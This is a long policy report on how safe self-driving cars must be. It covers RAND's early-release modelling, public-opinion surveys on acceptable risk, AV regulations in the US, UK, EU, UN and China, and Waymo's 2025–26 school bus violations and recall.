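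## Should deployment wait until the machine is far better than people?

Human drivers continue to cause deaths while an operator gathers evidence for a safety case. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports 39,345 deaths on US roads in 2024, about 108 a day. The researchers, who work at Waymo, describe these deaths as the consequence of not adopting new safety technology. If delay leads to more deaths, a regulator might do better to accept a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers.

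### RAND's case for early release

RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared letting consumers use automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves tested these policies in 500 imagined futures, varying how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much they change total travel, and how safe other cars become. Early release saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the futures in the short term, and in every one in the long term.

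RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures in detail:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars are about 90% better than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late cars go on sale, so waiting never produces a better car in this example. This result follows from the assumption that cars learn from the miles they drive, so a large fleet improves faster than a few test cars. The report says waiting would do about as well only if cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, which it describes as implausible.

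Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model calculates what follows from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict the future. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and said this had no influence on the report.

### A small version of the model

Suppose human drivers would cause 36,000 deaths a year if they did all the driving. Automated cars take over 2% of the miles in their first year and another 2 percentage points each year after that, which would bring them to RAND's 80% after 40 years. Then:

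deaths prevented in a year = 36,000 × automated share of miles × improvement over human drivers

If cars released now start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve by 8 percentage points a year until they are 90% safer, they will be 42% safer in year 5. If they do 10% of the driving that year, they will prevent about 1,500 deaths that year.

The alternative is to keep the cars off the road for five years. To isolate the effect of learning, assume the late fleet starts at the size the early fleet would have reached by then. The table shows deaths prevented over 15 years under three assumptions about where improvement comes from.

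| Source of improvement | Release now | Wait five years | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road use only, so an unreleased car stays 10% better | 65,100 | 39,500 | 25,600 more deaths |
| Development work only, which yields a 90% better car after five years, and released cars get it as an update | 69,100 | 68,000 | 1,100 more deaths |
| As above, but released cars can't take the update and keep gaining 8 points a year | 65,100 | 68,000 | 3,000 fewer deaths |

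Waiting loses more than 20 times as many lives in the first row as in the second, and the two rows differ only in whether deployment causes the improvement. If it does, a regulator who insisted on a 90% better car would never get one, and none of the 65,100 lives would be saved. Waiting saves more lives only in the third row, where early buyers keep cars that can't run the better system, perhaps because the cars lack the right sensors.

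Part of RAND's result also comes from a head start in building the fleet. If the late fleet had to start from 2% of miles in year 6, it would prevent only 35,600 deaths even with the 90% better car, and early release would prevent more in every row.

The record since 2017 doesn't fit RAND's learning assumption very well. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, yet Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Large gains were apparently possible without widespread deployment, although they took the company more than 15 years. The reduction in pedestrian injuries was 92% after 56.7 million miles and 93% after 271.3 million, so nearly five times the driving made little measurable difference. Waymo was also expanding into new areas during that time, which may have hidden some improvement.

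But Waymo didn't wait for a finished product either. It has expanded in stages, an option that neither of RAND's two futures includes. The RAND report itself suggested that "a middle ground" in performance requirements might save the most lives, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

### Is the car really 10% better?

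RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. The formula in Kalra's earlier study with Paddock implies that proving a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or roughly 245 years at Waymo's current pace. Proving the same reduction in injuries would take about 720 million miles. A regulator that follows the 10% rule will have to rely on predictions, and some of the cars it approves may be worse than human drivers.

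In the model, if cars learn from road use, mistakenly releasing a car that starts out 10% worse than people causes about 100 extra deaths in its first two years but prevents a net total of about 54,000 over 15 years. The same reasoning would justify knowingly releasing a dangerous car so that it could learn.

More travel can also cancel a small safety gain. If cars are 10% safer per mile, total deaths rise once people travel just over 11% further, but if cars are 90% safer, people would have to travel more than ten times as far for deaths to rise.

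### The public as test subjects

Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, object that companies test dangerous machines on people who don't know they are part of an experiment. They point out that even during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers tested vaccines for safety before releasing them widely. They want to borrow three protections from medical research: better informed consent, a rule that existing safeguards stay in place, and fuller reporting of harm, so that the public can scrutinise a trial and somebody can stop it. They don't ask for randomised trials of robots or onerous testing before every release.

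Their main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The Volvo came with emergency braking that helped protect pedestrians, but Uber had disabled it to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", in the company's words. The chief research officer of IIHS at the time thought the factory system might have prevented her death.

Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a writer who finds it odd that companies keep testing cars on public roads after deaths that would surely have halted a drug trial. One reply is that the tests should be judged by whether more people die than would have died otherwise, and a car that really is 10% better than human drivers meets that standard. The writer isn't convinced, because a drug company can't escape regulation by arguing that some patients would have died anyway.

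The reply works against a demand to stop all public testing, since that would leave pedestrians with the more dangerous human driver. It fails when the car is worse than the driver it replaces, or when nobody knows whether it is. Consent can't justify the trial in those cases, because a sign on the car may inform a pedestrian, but she can't withdraw without leaving the street. The other two protections don't depend on her agreement. A regulator can require a test car to keep its factory braking and a trained safety driver until there is good evidence that the car does better without them. The regulator can also require reports of both crashes and mileage, so that it knows when to stop the trial.

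### Losers and setbacks

*The Enemy of Good* counts total deaths, which can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) raises this objection to similar arguments. A small overall improvement can hide a large shift. Pedestrians are about 18% of those killed, so if their deaths rose by 36% and all other deaths fell by 20%, the total would still fall by 10%. If total deaths fell by 90%, fewer pedestrians would die than now, even if every remaining victim were a pedestrian. But child pedestrians are such a small share of the total that their deaths could rise even then.

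Delay also harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance. Society has accepted safety devices that kill some people. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags caused 320 deaths in the United States up to 2009 and saved 50,457 lives up to 2017, while engineers redesigned them to reduce the danger. But airbags endanger people inside the car, who also benefit from them, so they are a weaker precedent for putting pedestrians at risk. Koopman's constraints, which include a limit on shifting risk from one group to another, would allow early release only for cars that protect each group.

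A backlash after a bad crash could also lead to more deaths than early release prevents. Kalra conceded that a backlash could halt the industry and that this might cause the greatest loss of life over time. In the second row of the small model, early release saves only 1,100 more lives than waiting. Waiting would save more lives if early release added more than about 1.6 percentage points to the chance of a crash that ended all automated driving for the 15 years.

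The 2023 Cruise crash is the closest real example of a crash causing a backlash. Zipper recounts that Cruise paid the victim a settlement of roughly $10 million, that California regulators fined the company for being less than truthful about the crash, and that General Motors shut Cruise down in December 2024. But the damage didn't spread to the whole industry. According to IIHS, Waymo's driverless travel in San Francisco grew from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. One case can't rule out a wider backlash after a worse crash, especially one that killed a child.

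### Cheaper ways to save lives

RAND compared early automated cars with late ones. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, complain that this kind of argument pushes other remedies out of the discussion. They favour the "Safe System" approach, which uses lower speeds, roundabouts and barriers to keep people's mistakes on the road from being fatal. They cite a study of 53 countries in which those that had adopted the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines, and report that deaths in Minnesota fell by 40% in ten years. The approach may not account for the whole difference, because places that adopt it may also have better hospitals or newer cars.

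Zipper also lists devices that stop drivers from speeding, restrictions on very large SUVs, and automatic traffic cameras. He notes that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and that neither has robotaxis. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher charges for cars and stricter enforcement.

A city can do all this and also allow robotaxis, as Zipper accepts. He worries that politicians will use the promise of automation as an excuse to put off unpopular decisions. Walker Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, see a political advantage in robotaxis, because governments find it easier to impose strict rules on a few fleets than on millions of motorists. Still, cheaper measures weaken the case for deploying robotaxis quickly. If they halved deaths from human driving, every figure in the small model's table would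 halve too.

### What is left of the argument

Waymo has passed RAND's 75% threshold for injuries and 90% for serious injuries, though its record on deaths is still too short to judge. The choice between deploying a car that is 10% better than people and waiting for a far better one is largely out of date for surface streets in Waymo's five areas, but it still matters for newcomers, cities with snow and freeways.

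In these cases waiting leads to far fewer deaths than RAND's totals suggest. Suppose Waymo would drive a quarter of its 4 million weekly miles on freeways, and a regulator keeps it off them for six months. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths over those 26 million miles, so even a perfect car would save less than one life. RAND's figures run to hundreds of thousands of deaths because RAND assumes that automated cars take over most of the country's driving. Even in its first year, the small model's fleet drives more than 300 times as many miles as Waymo does now. A regulator can reasonably be patient with a small fleet on a new kind of road, but the number of deaths caused by delay grows with the fleet.

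### Should newcomers have to match the best machine?

Medical research offers a precedent for a stricter benchmark. Since 2000, the Declaration of Helsinki has advocated placebo trials only where no proven treatment exists, according to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*. By analogy, once a city has a robotaxi service that is far safer than human drivers, a new service that is only slightly safer than human drivers may no longer be good enough. The French railway rule GAMAB could lead to the same conclusion.

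Whether a new autonomous vehicle service reduces injuries depends on whose miles it replaces. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo has 0.67. A service 10% better than human drivers would have 3.39, so it would reduce injuries only if at least 88% of its miles replaced human driving rather than Waymo rides. For a service 50% better, the share falls to 39%.

A strict benchmark also protects the company that sets it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry favor Waymo because of its head start. Walker Smith and Wansley warn of a Waymo monopoly and argue that competition is good for safety, because rival companies try different designs and testing methods, and if hackers ground one fleet, another can keep running. Walker Smith and Wansley want any company to be free to enter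 the market and grow, but consider this compatible with a safety review before deployment, such as California's permits.

Limiting the size of the trial reconciles most of these concerns. Over its first million miles, a newcomer that was 10% better than human drivers would have about three more injury crashes than Waymo, which may be acceptable in exchange for a second company. Over 100 million miles, it would have about 270 more. A regulator could therefore admit newcomers that match human drivers, cap their mileage, and raise the cap only as their crash rate approached that of the best fleet on similar streets. The difference would show by 5 million miles, when the newcomer would have had about 17 injury crashes, compared with three or four at Waymo's rate.

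This would work only if newcomers had to disclose their mileage. There is currently "no common yardstick" for comparing companies' safety claims, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

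## What level of safety does the public ask for?

RAND's case for releasing autonomous cars early assumes that people will use them. A robotaxi that was 10% safer than human drivers would prevent few deaths if hardly anyone rode in it. Several researchers have therefore tried to find out how safe people want autonomous cars to be.

### Four times safer, or a hundred?

*Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018) describes a survey that Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. They showed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, different levels of risk, expressed for example as one death per a given number of kilometres or people. A random half of the residents judged these as the risks of human-driven cars, and the rest judged them as the risks of self-driving cars. Respondents rated each level "never accept", "hard to accept",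 "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The results implied that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths, or 0.6 to 0.7 of a nine.

The survey also produced a much stricter figure, as the risk that half the respondents accepted from self-driving cars was about one death a year per 2 million people. That is 350 times lower than the world's actual road death rate of 17.4 per 100,000 people a year. If the ratio of four or five also holds on this scale, the respondents would have accepted human driving only if it were 70 to 90 times safer than it is. In a 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, people similarly judged most current risks to be too high.

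Based on both results, Liu and colleagues would call a car unacceptable if it is less safe than human drivers, tolerable if it is four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable if it is about 100 times as safe, which is close to the safety of trains and airliners. Their respondents were a convenience sample from one city, so the exact multiples may not hold elsewhere.

Waymo's cars have 5.6 times fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 19 times fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death. These reductions would meet the tolerable level, except that the survey asked about deaths, and Waymo's record is still too short to judge its death rate.

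### People who think they drive well

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan looked for the reasons behind such demands in three surveys of 4,566 Americans, reported in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). In the first, 1,745 people imagined a ride-hailing company. For a random half, the company used self-driving cars; for the rest, it used human drivers and published their safety records. Each person moved a slider to the lowest level of safety they would accept, from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which Kalra and Groves modelled early release.

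Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everybody drove like them, and the median answer was 66%. They could be right, because a minority of reckless drivers can cause so many crashes that most people are safer than the average. To avoid this problem, the second survey had 896 people rank themselves against other American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of them, but half of all drivers can't be in the top quarter.

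In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly demanded more from the car. The third survey tested whether rating oneself highly causes the greater demand. Half of its 1,925 participants first read about people's tendency to overrate themselves. On average, they rated their own driving at the 61st percentile, while the other half rated theirs at the 73rd. They also demanded less of a human driver than the other half did, but about as much of a self-driving car.

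The illusion of being an above-average driver is real, but given this result, correcting it may not make people any more willing to ride in autonomous vehicles. This complicates the popular explanation in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026), which blames the illusion for slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

### Aversion, control, blame and dread

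Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person, has better experimental support. In the third survey, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68%. Shariff and colleagues assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference must come from whether the driver was a machine. A few people were more lenient with the machine. In the second survey, 19 people would have ridden in a self-driving car that ranked among the worst 1% of drivers, while only one would have accepted such a human driver.

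Many people also dislike having no control. METRO Magazine's *Only 12% of drivers would feel safe in driverless car, report says* (2020) describes a survey by the motoring organisation AAA in which 72% of American adults said they would feel safer if they could take over when something went wrong. Lack of control can't fully explain the gap of 11 percentage points, because the respondent was a passenger in both versions. But a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, so it may explain part of the gap.

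In two experiments, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* found that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver, whether or not the situation was especially hard for machines. But *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people also blame human drivers of partially automated cars for crashes they could not reasonably avoid.

A related mechanism is betrayal aversion, an especially strong reaction to harm from something meant to protect people. In experiments by Koehler and Gershoff, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted nearly twice the total chance of a bad outcome to avoid the betrayal. Shariff and colleagues suspect that constant promises of safety make a robotaxi crash feel like a betrayal too, though these experiments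 didn't involve cars.

The evidence for dread, a strong emotional reaction to a particular kind of harm, is weaker. AAA found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The rise could be an emotional response to a widely reported death or a sensible change of mind about a technology that had just performed badly.

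### Polls in 2025 and 2026

Most polls ask whether people would ride in a driverless car, not how safe it should be. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In a March poll, 53% said they would never ride in one (CoMotion, *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem*). *Robotaxis still not mainstream* (hi-tech.ua) gives that poll's sample as 2,081 people and reports that trust stayed limited even when the question assumed completely safe cars. Greater reliability would not persuade people who still refuse on that assumption.

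British opinion is similar. The Harris Poll UK's *We'll Try Driverless Taxis Before We Trust Them* reports that 49% of people think driverless taxis would be less safe than ordinary ones and 28% think they would be safer. The Greater London Authority found that 42% of Londoners oppose robotaxis in the city and 29% support them. The most common worry, which 48% named, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies.

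Pedestrians get less attention. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report on a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. Only 22% would feel comfortable walking or cycling near an automated car, slightly fewer than the 25% who would feel comfortable riding in one alone. But Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did, according to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026).

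Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports on a survey of more than 3,000 Americans in which most parents said they would not let their under-18s ride in a robotaxi. Parents in areas with Waymo service were more willing. The table compares people with and without experience of the cars.

| Answer | With experience | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Would let their children ride (Kothari) | 30% in Waymo areas | 12% elsewhere |
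| Robotaxis should be legal (Kothari) | 52% in Waymo areas | 34% elsewhere |
| Very or extremely comfortable riding (Bishop) | 40% of past riders | 5% of others |
| Comfortable riding alone (Batur and Pendyala) | 72% of past riders | 21% of others |

The question about children concerns them as passengers, and a parent can refuse the ride. It doesn't measure what parents would accept from cars that drive past a school.

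Opinion also differs a lot among cities with robotaxis. In a San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. But *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents doubted the cars' safety. Fox 4's *Poll* (2026) reports a campaign group's finding that 36% of people in Austin considered automated vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, where Waymo's service is newer.

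### One crash at a time

Koopman expects these opinions to depend on individual crashes rather than crash rates. After each dramatic crash, he argues, people will ask "would a human driver have done better?" They will imagine themselves at the wheel, probably overestimating their own skill, and the company will get no credit for crashes that didn't happen. His example is the 2023 Cruise crash, whose worst moment was a mistake that no human driver would have made.

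The UK Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in which 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk discussed the "careful and competent" driver standard. Participants described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and didn't naturally think of it in terms of casualty statistics. When they considered particular incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them.

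*Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) treats overreaction to accidents as an obstacle that the industry should overcome. Koopman thinks some of the reaction is reasonable. In his thought experiment, automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every remaining victim is a child hit in a school-zone crosswalk by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts that anyone would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

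The opposing view is that people get used to machines that work. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, told the Chronicle that people once feared elevators, which also used to have human operators. San Francisco fits his view fairly well. Even after the Cruise crash and the December 2025 power cut, people there who like the cars outnumber those who don't by more than two to one.

The comparisons in the table are weaker evidence for Templeton's view than they look. People who already felt comfortable were more likely to take a ride, and each poll was taken at a single time, so none shows the same people changing their minds. Even if experience does change minds, a smooth trip teaches a rider almost nothing about the rate of serious crashes. The polls are therefore better evidence that familiarity leads to acceptance than that a good safety record does.

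Koopman allows that people may become more forgiving if robotaxis prove 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers. It might take that much partly because smaller improvements would still leave many deaths. If robotaxis did all American driving and were twice as safe as people, they would still be involved in about 50 deaths a day. At 10 times as safe there would be 10 a day, and at 100 times there would be one.

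Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, reaches a similar conclusion. He considers human drivers a reasonable starting point but told Sataua that if companies want to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". He gave no figure. If a magnitude means a factor of ten, or one nine, Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers by just over one magnitude on serious injuries and on injured pedestrians, but by only three-quarters of one on injuries overall.

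### Which evidence people believe

RAND's 2020 study *Safe Enough*, requested by Uber's self-driving division, examined which kinds of evidence people find convincing. Blumenthal summarises its survey of a standing consumer panel in *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*. Respondents saw combinations of good and bad evidence from eight sources, such as a favourable crash rate alongside an unfavourable verdict from a safety group. The researchers calculated how much each source affected respondents' judgements and asked them to rank the sources themselves.

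| Source | Rank by actual influence | Rank people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | 1 | 1 |
| State or local government | 2 | 6 |
| Federal government | 3 | 5 |
| Near-miss rate | 4 | 4 |
| Federal vehicle requirements | 5 | 3 |
| Safety advocacy group | 6 | 2 |
| Friends and family | 7 | 7 |
| The company | 8 | 8 |

People said they would listen to a safety group far more than to their state or local government, but the government's position influenced them more than the safety group's did. They said they would listen to the company least, and its position also influenced them least. Participants in the British workshops also distrusted information from manufacturers, and trusted independent audits and real-world safety data most.

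Crash rates came first in the survey, which seems to contradict Koopman, but the survey gave people a clear crash rate without also showing them a victim, such as an injured child. Crash rates can persuade people who are thinking about them, but after a bad crash most people may not be.

### Should policy follow these demands?

Some of the demands rest on factual mistakes. Many people misjudge their own driving, and the workshop participants knew little about how often human drivers crash. A regulator who insisted on the Tianjin respondents' factor of 350 would block cars that could save lives today.

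But people can hold to their demands even when they are better informed. Correcting people's view of their own driving barely changed how safe they wanted a machine to be. In the workshops, after hours of discussion with experts on hand, most participants still expected automated cars to be better than human drivers. One said of the standard, "I don't think it should be based on humans and what humans do." Another wanted to give the cars the same leniency that human drivers get after an accident. More data won't settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

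It also matters whom a preference puts at risk. A passenger who would rather ride with a more dangerous human driver mostly endangers herself, but if a city adopts her preference for everyone, pedestrians face the more dangerous driver too. The surveys that produced these multiples asked mainly about riding. This is a good reason not to turn a survey answer into a legal limit on crash rates.

The public has a stronger case when it asks for oversight. In the three Texas cities, 80% to 83% of respondents supported making companies report every collision. Batur and Pendyala found that three-quarters of Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and that people who have ridden in autonomous cars want this as much as those who haven't. People can want a company's figures checked without overrating their own driving, and checking the figures doesn't keep more dangerous drivers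 on the road.

### Putting nines into plain words

Waymo advertises "82% fewer injury causing crashes" to Londoners. A percentage like this doesn't show how many people get hurt. Reliability expressed as a number of nines, such as 99.999%, is even harder to interpret, because very different safety records all look nearly perfect. The table shows one result, Waymo's record of injured pedestrians through June 2026, in several ways.

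| Form | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, by Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 93% fewer | |
| Count over 271.3 million miles | 7 | 93 |
| Distance per injury | 39 million miles | 2.9 million miles |
| Miles without such an injury | 99.999997% | 99.99997% |
| Chance over a driving lifetime of 500,000 miles | 1 in 78 | 1 in 6 |
| Injuries a year if the fleet drove 50 million miles in San Francisco | about 1 | about 17 |

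The success rates are the same to the fourth decimal place, even though the failure rates differ thirteenfold. The driving lifetime, 10,000 miles a year for 50 years, is a familiar comparison. The San Francisco row shows what residents can expect, but both figures are probably too low because they use Waymo's average across all five of its areas, and San Francisco has more people on foot than most. Fifty million miles is nearly four times what Waymo drove in San Francisco without a driver in 2024.

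A city could give its residents the result like this:

> If these robotaxis drove 50 million miles a year here, we would expect them to injure about one pedestrian a year. The true average could be as low as one every two years or as high as nearly three a year. Human drivers would injure between 4 and 17 over the same distance, depending on the estimate. The cars have driven into closed construction zones and passed stopped school buses. We don't yet know whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do, or whether they protect children as well as adults.

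The range for human drivers uses the IIHS rate as the low figure and Waymo's as the high one. The notice is better coming from the city than from the company, given RAND's survey results. Blumenthal recommends simple statements based on data and warns that no single message works for everyone. The workshop participants also wanted the detailed data published. They admitted they might not read it all, but its availability made them trust the source more.

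Reimer thinks people accept a technology more readily when they understand its limits, though a company may worry that listing weaknesses will frighten them. He advises companies to promise less than they deliver. The research on betrayal gives another reason not to overpromise. For years, advocates promised that automation would prevent up to 94% of road deaths, because human error was the immediate cause of about that share. Shariff and colleagues point out that some of those crashes would have happened anyway and that machines add errors of their own.

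Even honestly presented figures won't make everyone agree. In the workshops, people who thought most drivers were careful and competent considered Britain's casualty figures proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who already felt unsafe on the road thought the figures were high.

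## What do regulators require, and when do they step in?

People who distrust driverless cars can refuse to ride in them, but on the street they depend on regulators to limit the risk. Few regulators set a maximum crash rate. The main legal systems differ more over who must approve a car, and when, than over how safe it must be.

### The rules in late 2026

| Rules | Is there a number? | Who approves the car before use? | What does the company file? |
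|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No | Nobody approves the driving software | Crash and defect reports |
| California | Minimum test mileage, but no crash rate | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), plus the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | Test data, safety case, passenger safety plan |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No | Transport secretary | Evidence that the car meets the Act's safety test |
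| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | An indicative one death per 10 million hours | A national approval authority | Safety analysis, test results, reports from service |
| UN Regulation 157, for motorway lane-keeping | Numerical tests of manoeuvres, but no crash rate | A national approval authority | Safety analysis, test results |
| China's 2023 national pilot rules | No | National ministries, with the host city's support | Test record, safety and emergency plans |

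American federal law mostly applies after something has gone wrong. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, must report crashes, and must recall any vehicle with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but it doesn't approve or comment on them. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes most of these assessments as high-level narratives. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would set federal safety standards, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*.

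California requires companies to get permission before they run a driverless service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark in Waymo's cities. The mileage requirement can therefore screen out very dangerous cars, but the DMV has to rely on other evidence to judge the rest.

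Much of that evidence is in the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to cover equipment faults, misjudgements by fault-free software, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations. The company must also report a year's collisions, hard-braking events and stranded cars. To expand into a new area, it needs an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles. The DMV can consult outside experts, and grants a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define that term.

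The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) approved Waymo's expansion into more of northern and southern California nine months after the DMV had done so. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its trolleys and that cities should have a say. Commission staff rejected the protest because the Commission had already settled the question of local control and road safety is the DMV's job. A city therefore can't veto the service, even if its residents never agreed to the risk. Its emergency officials can only order the cars out of an area during an incident, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

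The UK Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer than they would be without those cars. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance, but neither aim has a numerical target. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027, and has created a separate permit scheme for pilot passenger services before then.

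The EU has come closest to putting a death rate in law. Its 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to choose their own acceptance criteria, and a footnote gives an indicative rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 30 miles an hour, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate. A manufacturer can use another measure if it shows that the car poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

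UN Regulation 157, which many European and Asian countries apply, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. Broadly, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in ahead whenever the time to collision, in seconds, exceeds:

closing speed in metres per second / 12 + 0.35

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car must avoid the crash if it has more than about 1.2 seconds before impact. Inspectors can check this on a test track, unlike a death rate. The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving, based on safety cases and audits.

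China's national pilot rules require a carmaker and an operator to apply together. In December 2025 the industry ministry approved the first two models under the programme, both of which still need a driver ready to take over. Robotaxis operate mainly under city permits and local rules, such as the regulations that took effect in Beijing in April 2025.

### The school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the intentions of other road users. Some of the cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo describes this cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The feature that keeps cars from blocking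 buses predated the update but hadn't caused this behaviour before.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus while children were getting off. Atlanta's schools eventually recorded six violations. In Austin, bus cameras recorded many more, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal.

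On 5 November, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. By 20 November the district had counted five more violations and put the average at 1.5 a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Waymo's filing shows that the rollout began on 5 November and ended on 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that didn't yet have the fix. Even so, a school that relied on the letter would have thought the problem was over.

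The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's schools also asked for a pause at pickup and drop-off times (Education Week, 2026). On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would pause and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

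Waymo refused to pause. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to a district spokesman, the company had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after it said it had fixed the problem. Waymo answered questions about the federal investigation by citing its overall record, including 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. It also said the update had made its cars better than people around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

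Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and still decided on 2 December to recall the software. All 3,067 recalled vehicles already had the update, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. It did give NHTSA a formal description of the fault and the remedy to check later events against.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading students. The car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus and that there were no crashes. By mid-January, Austin had counted 24 violations.

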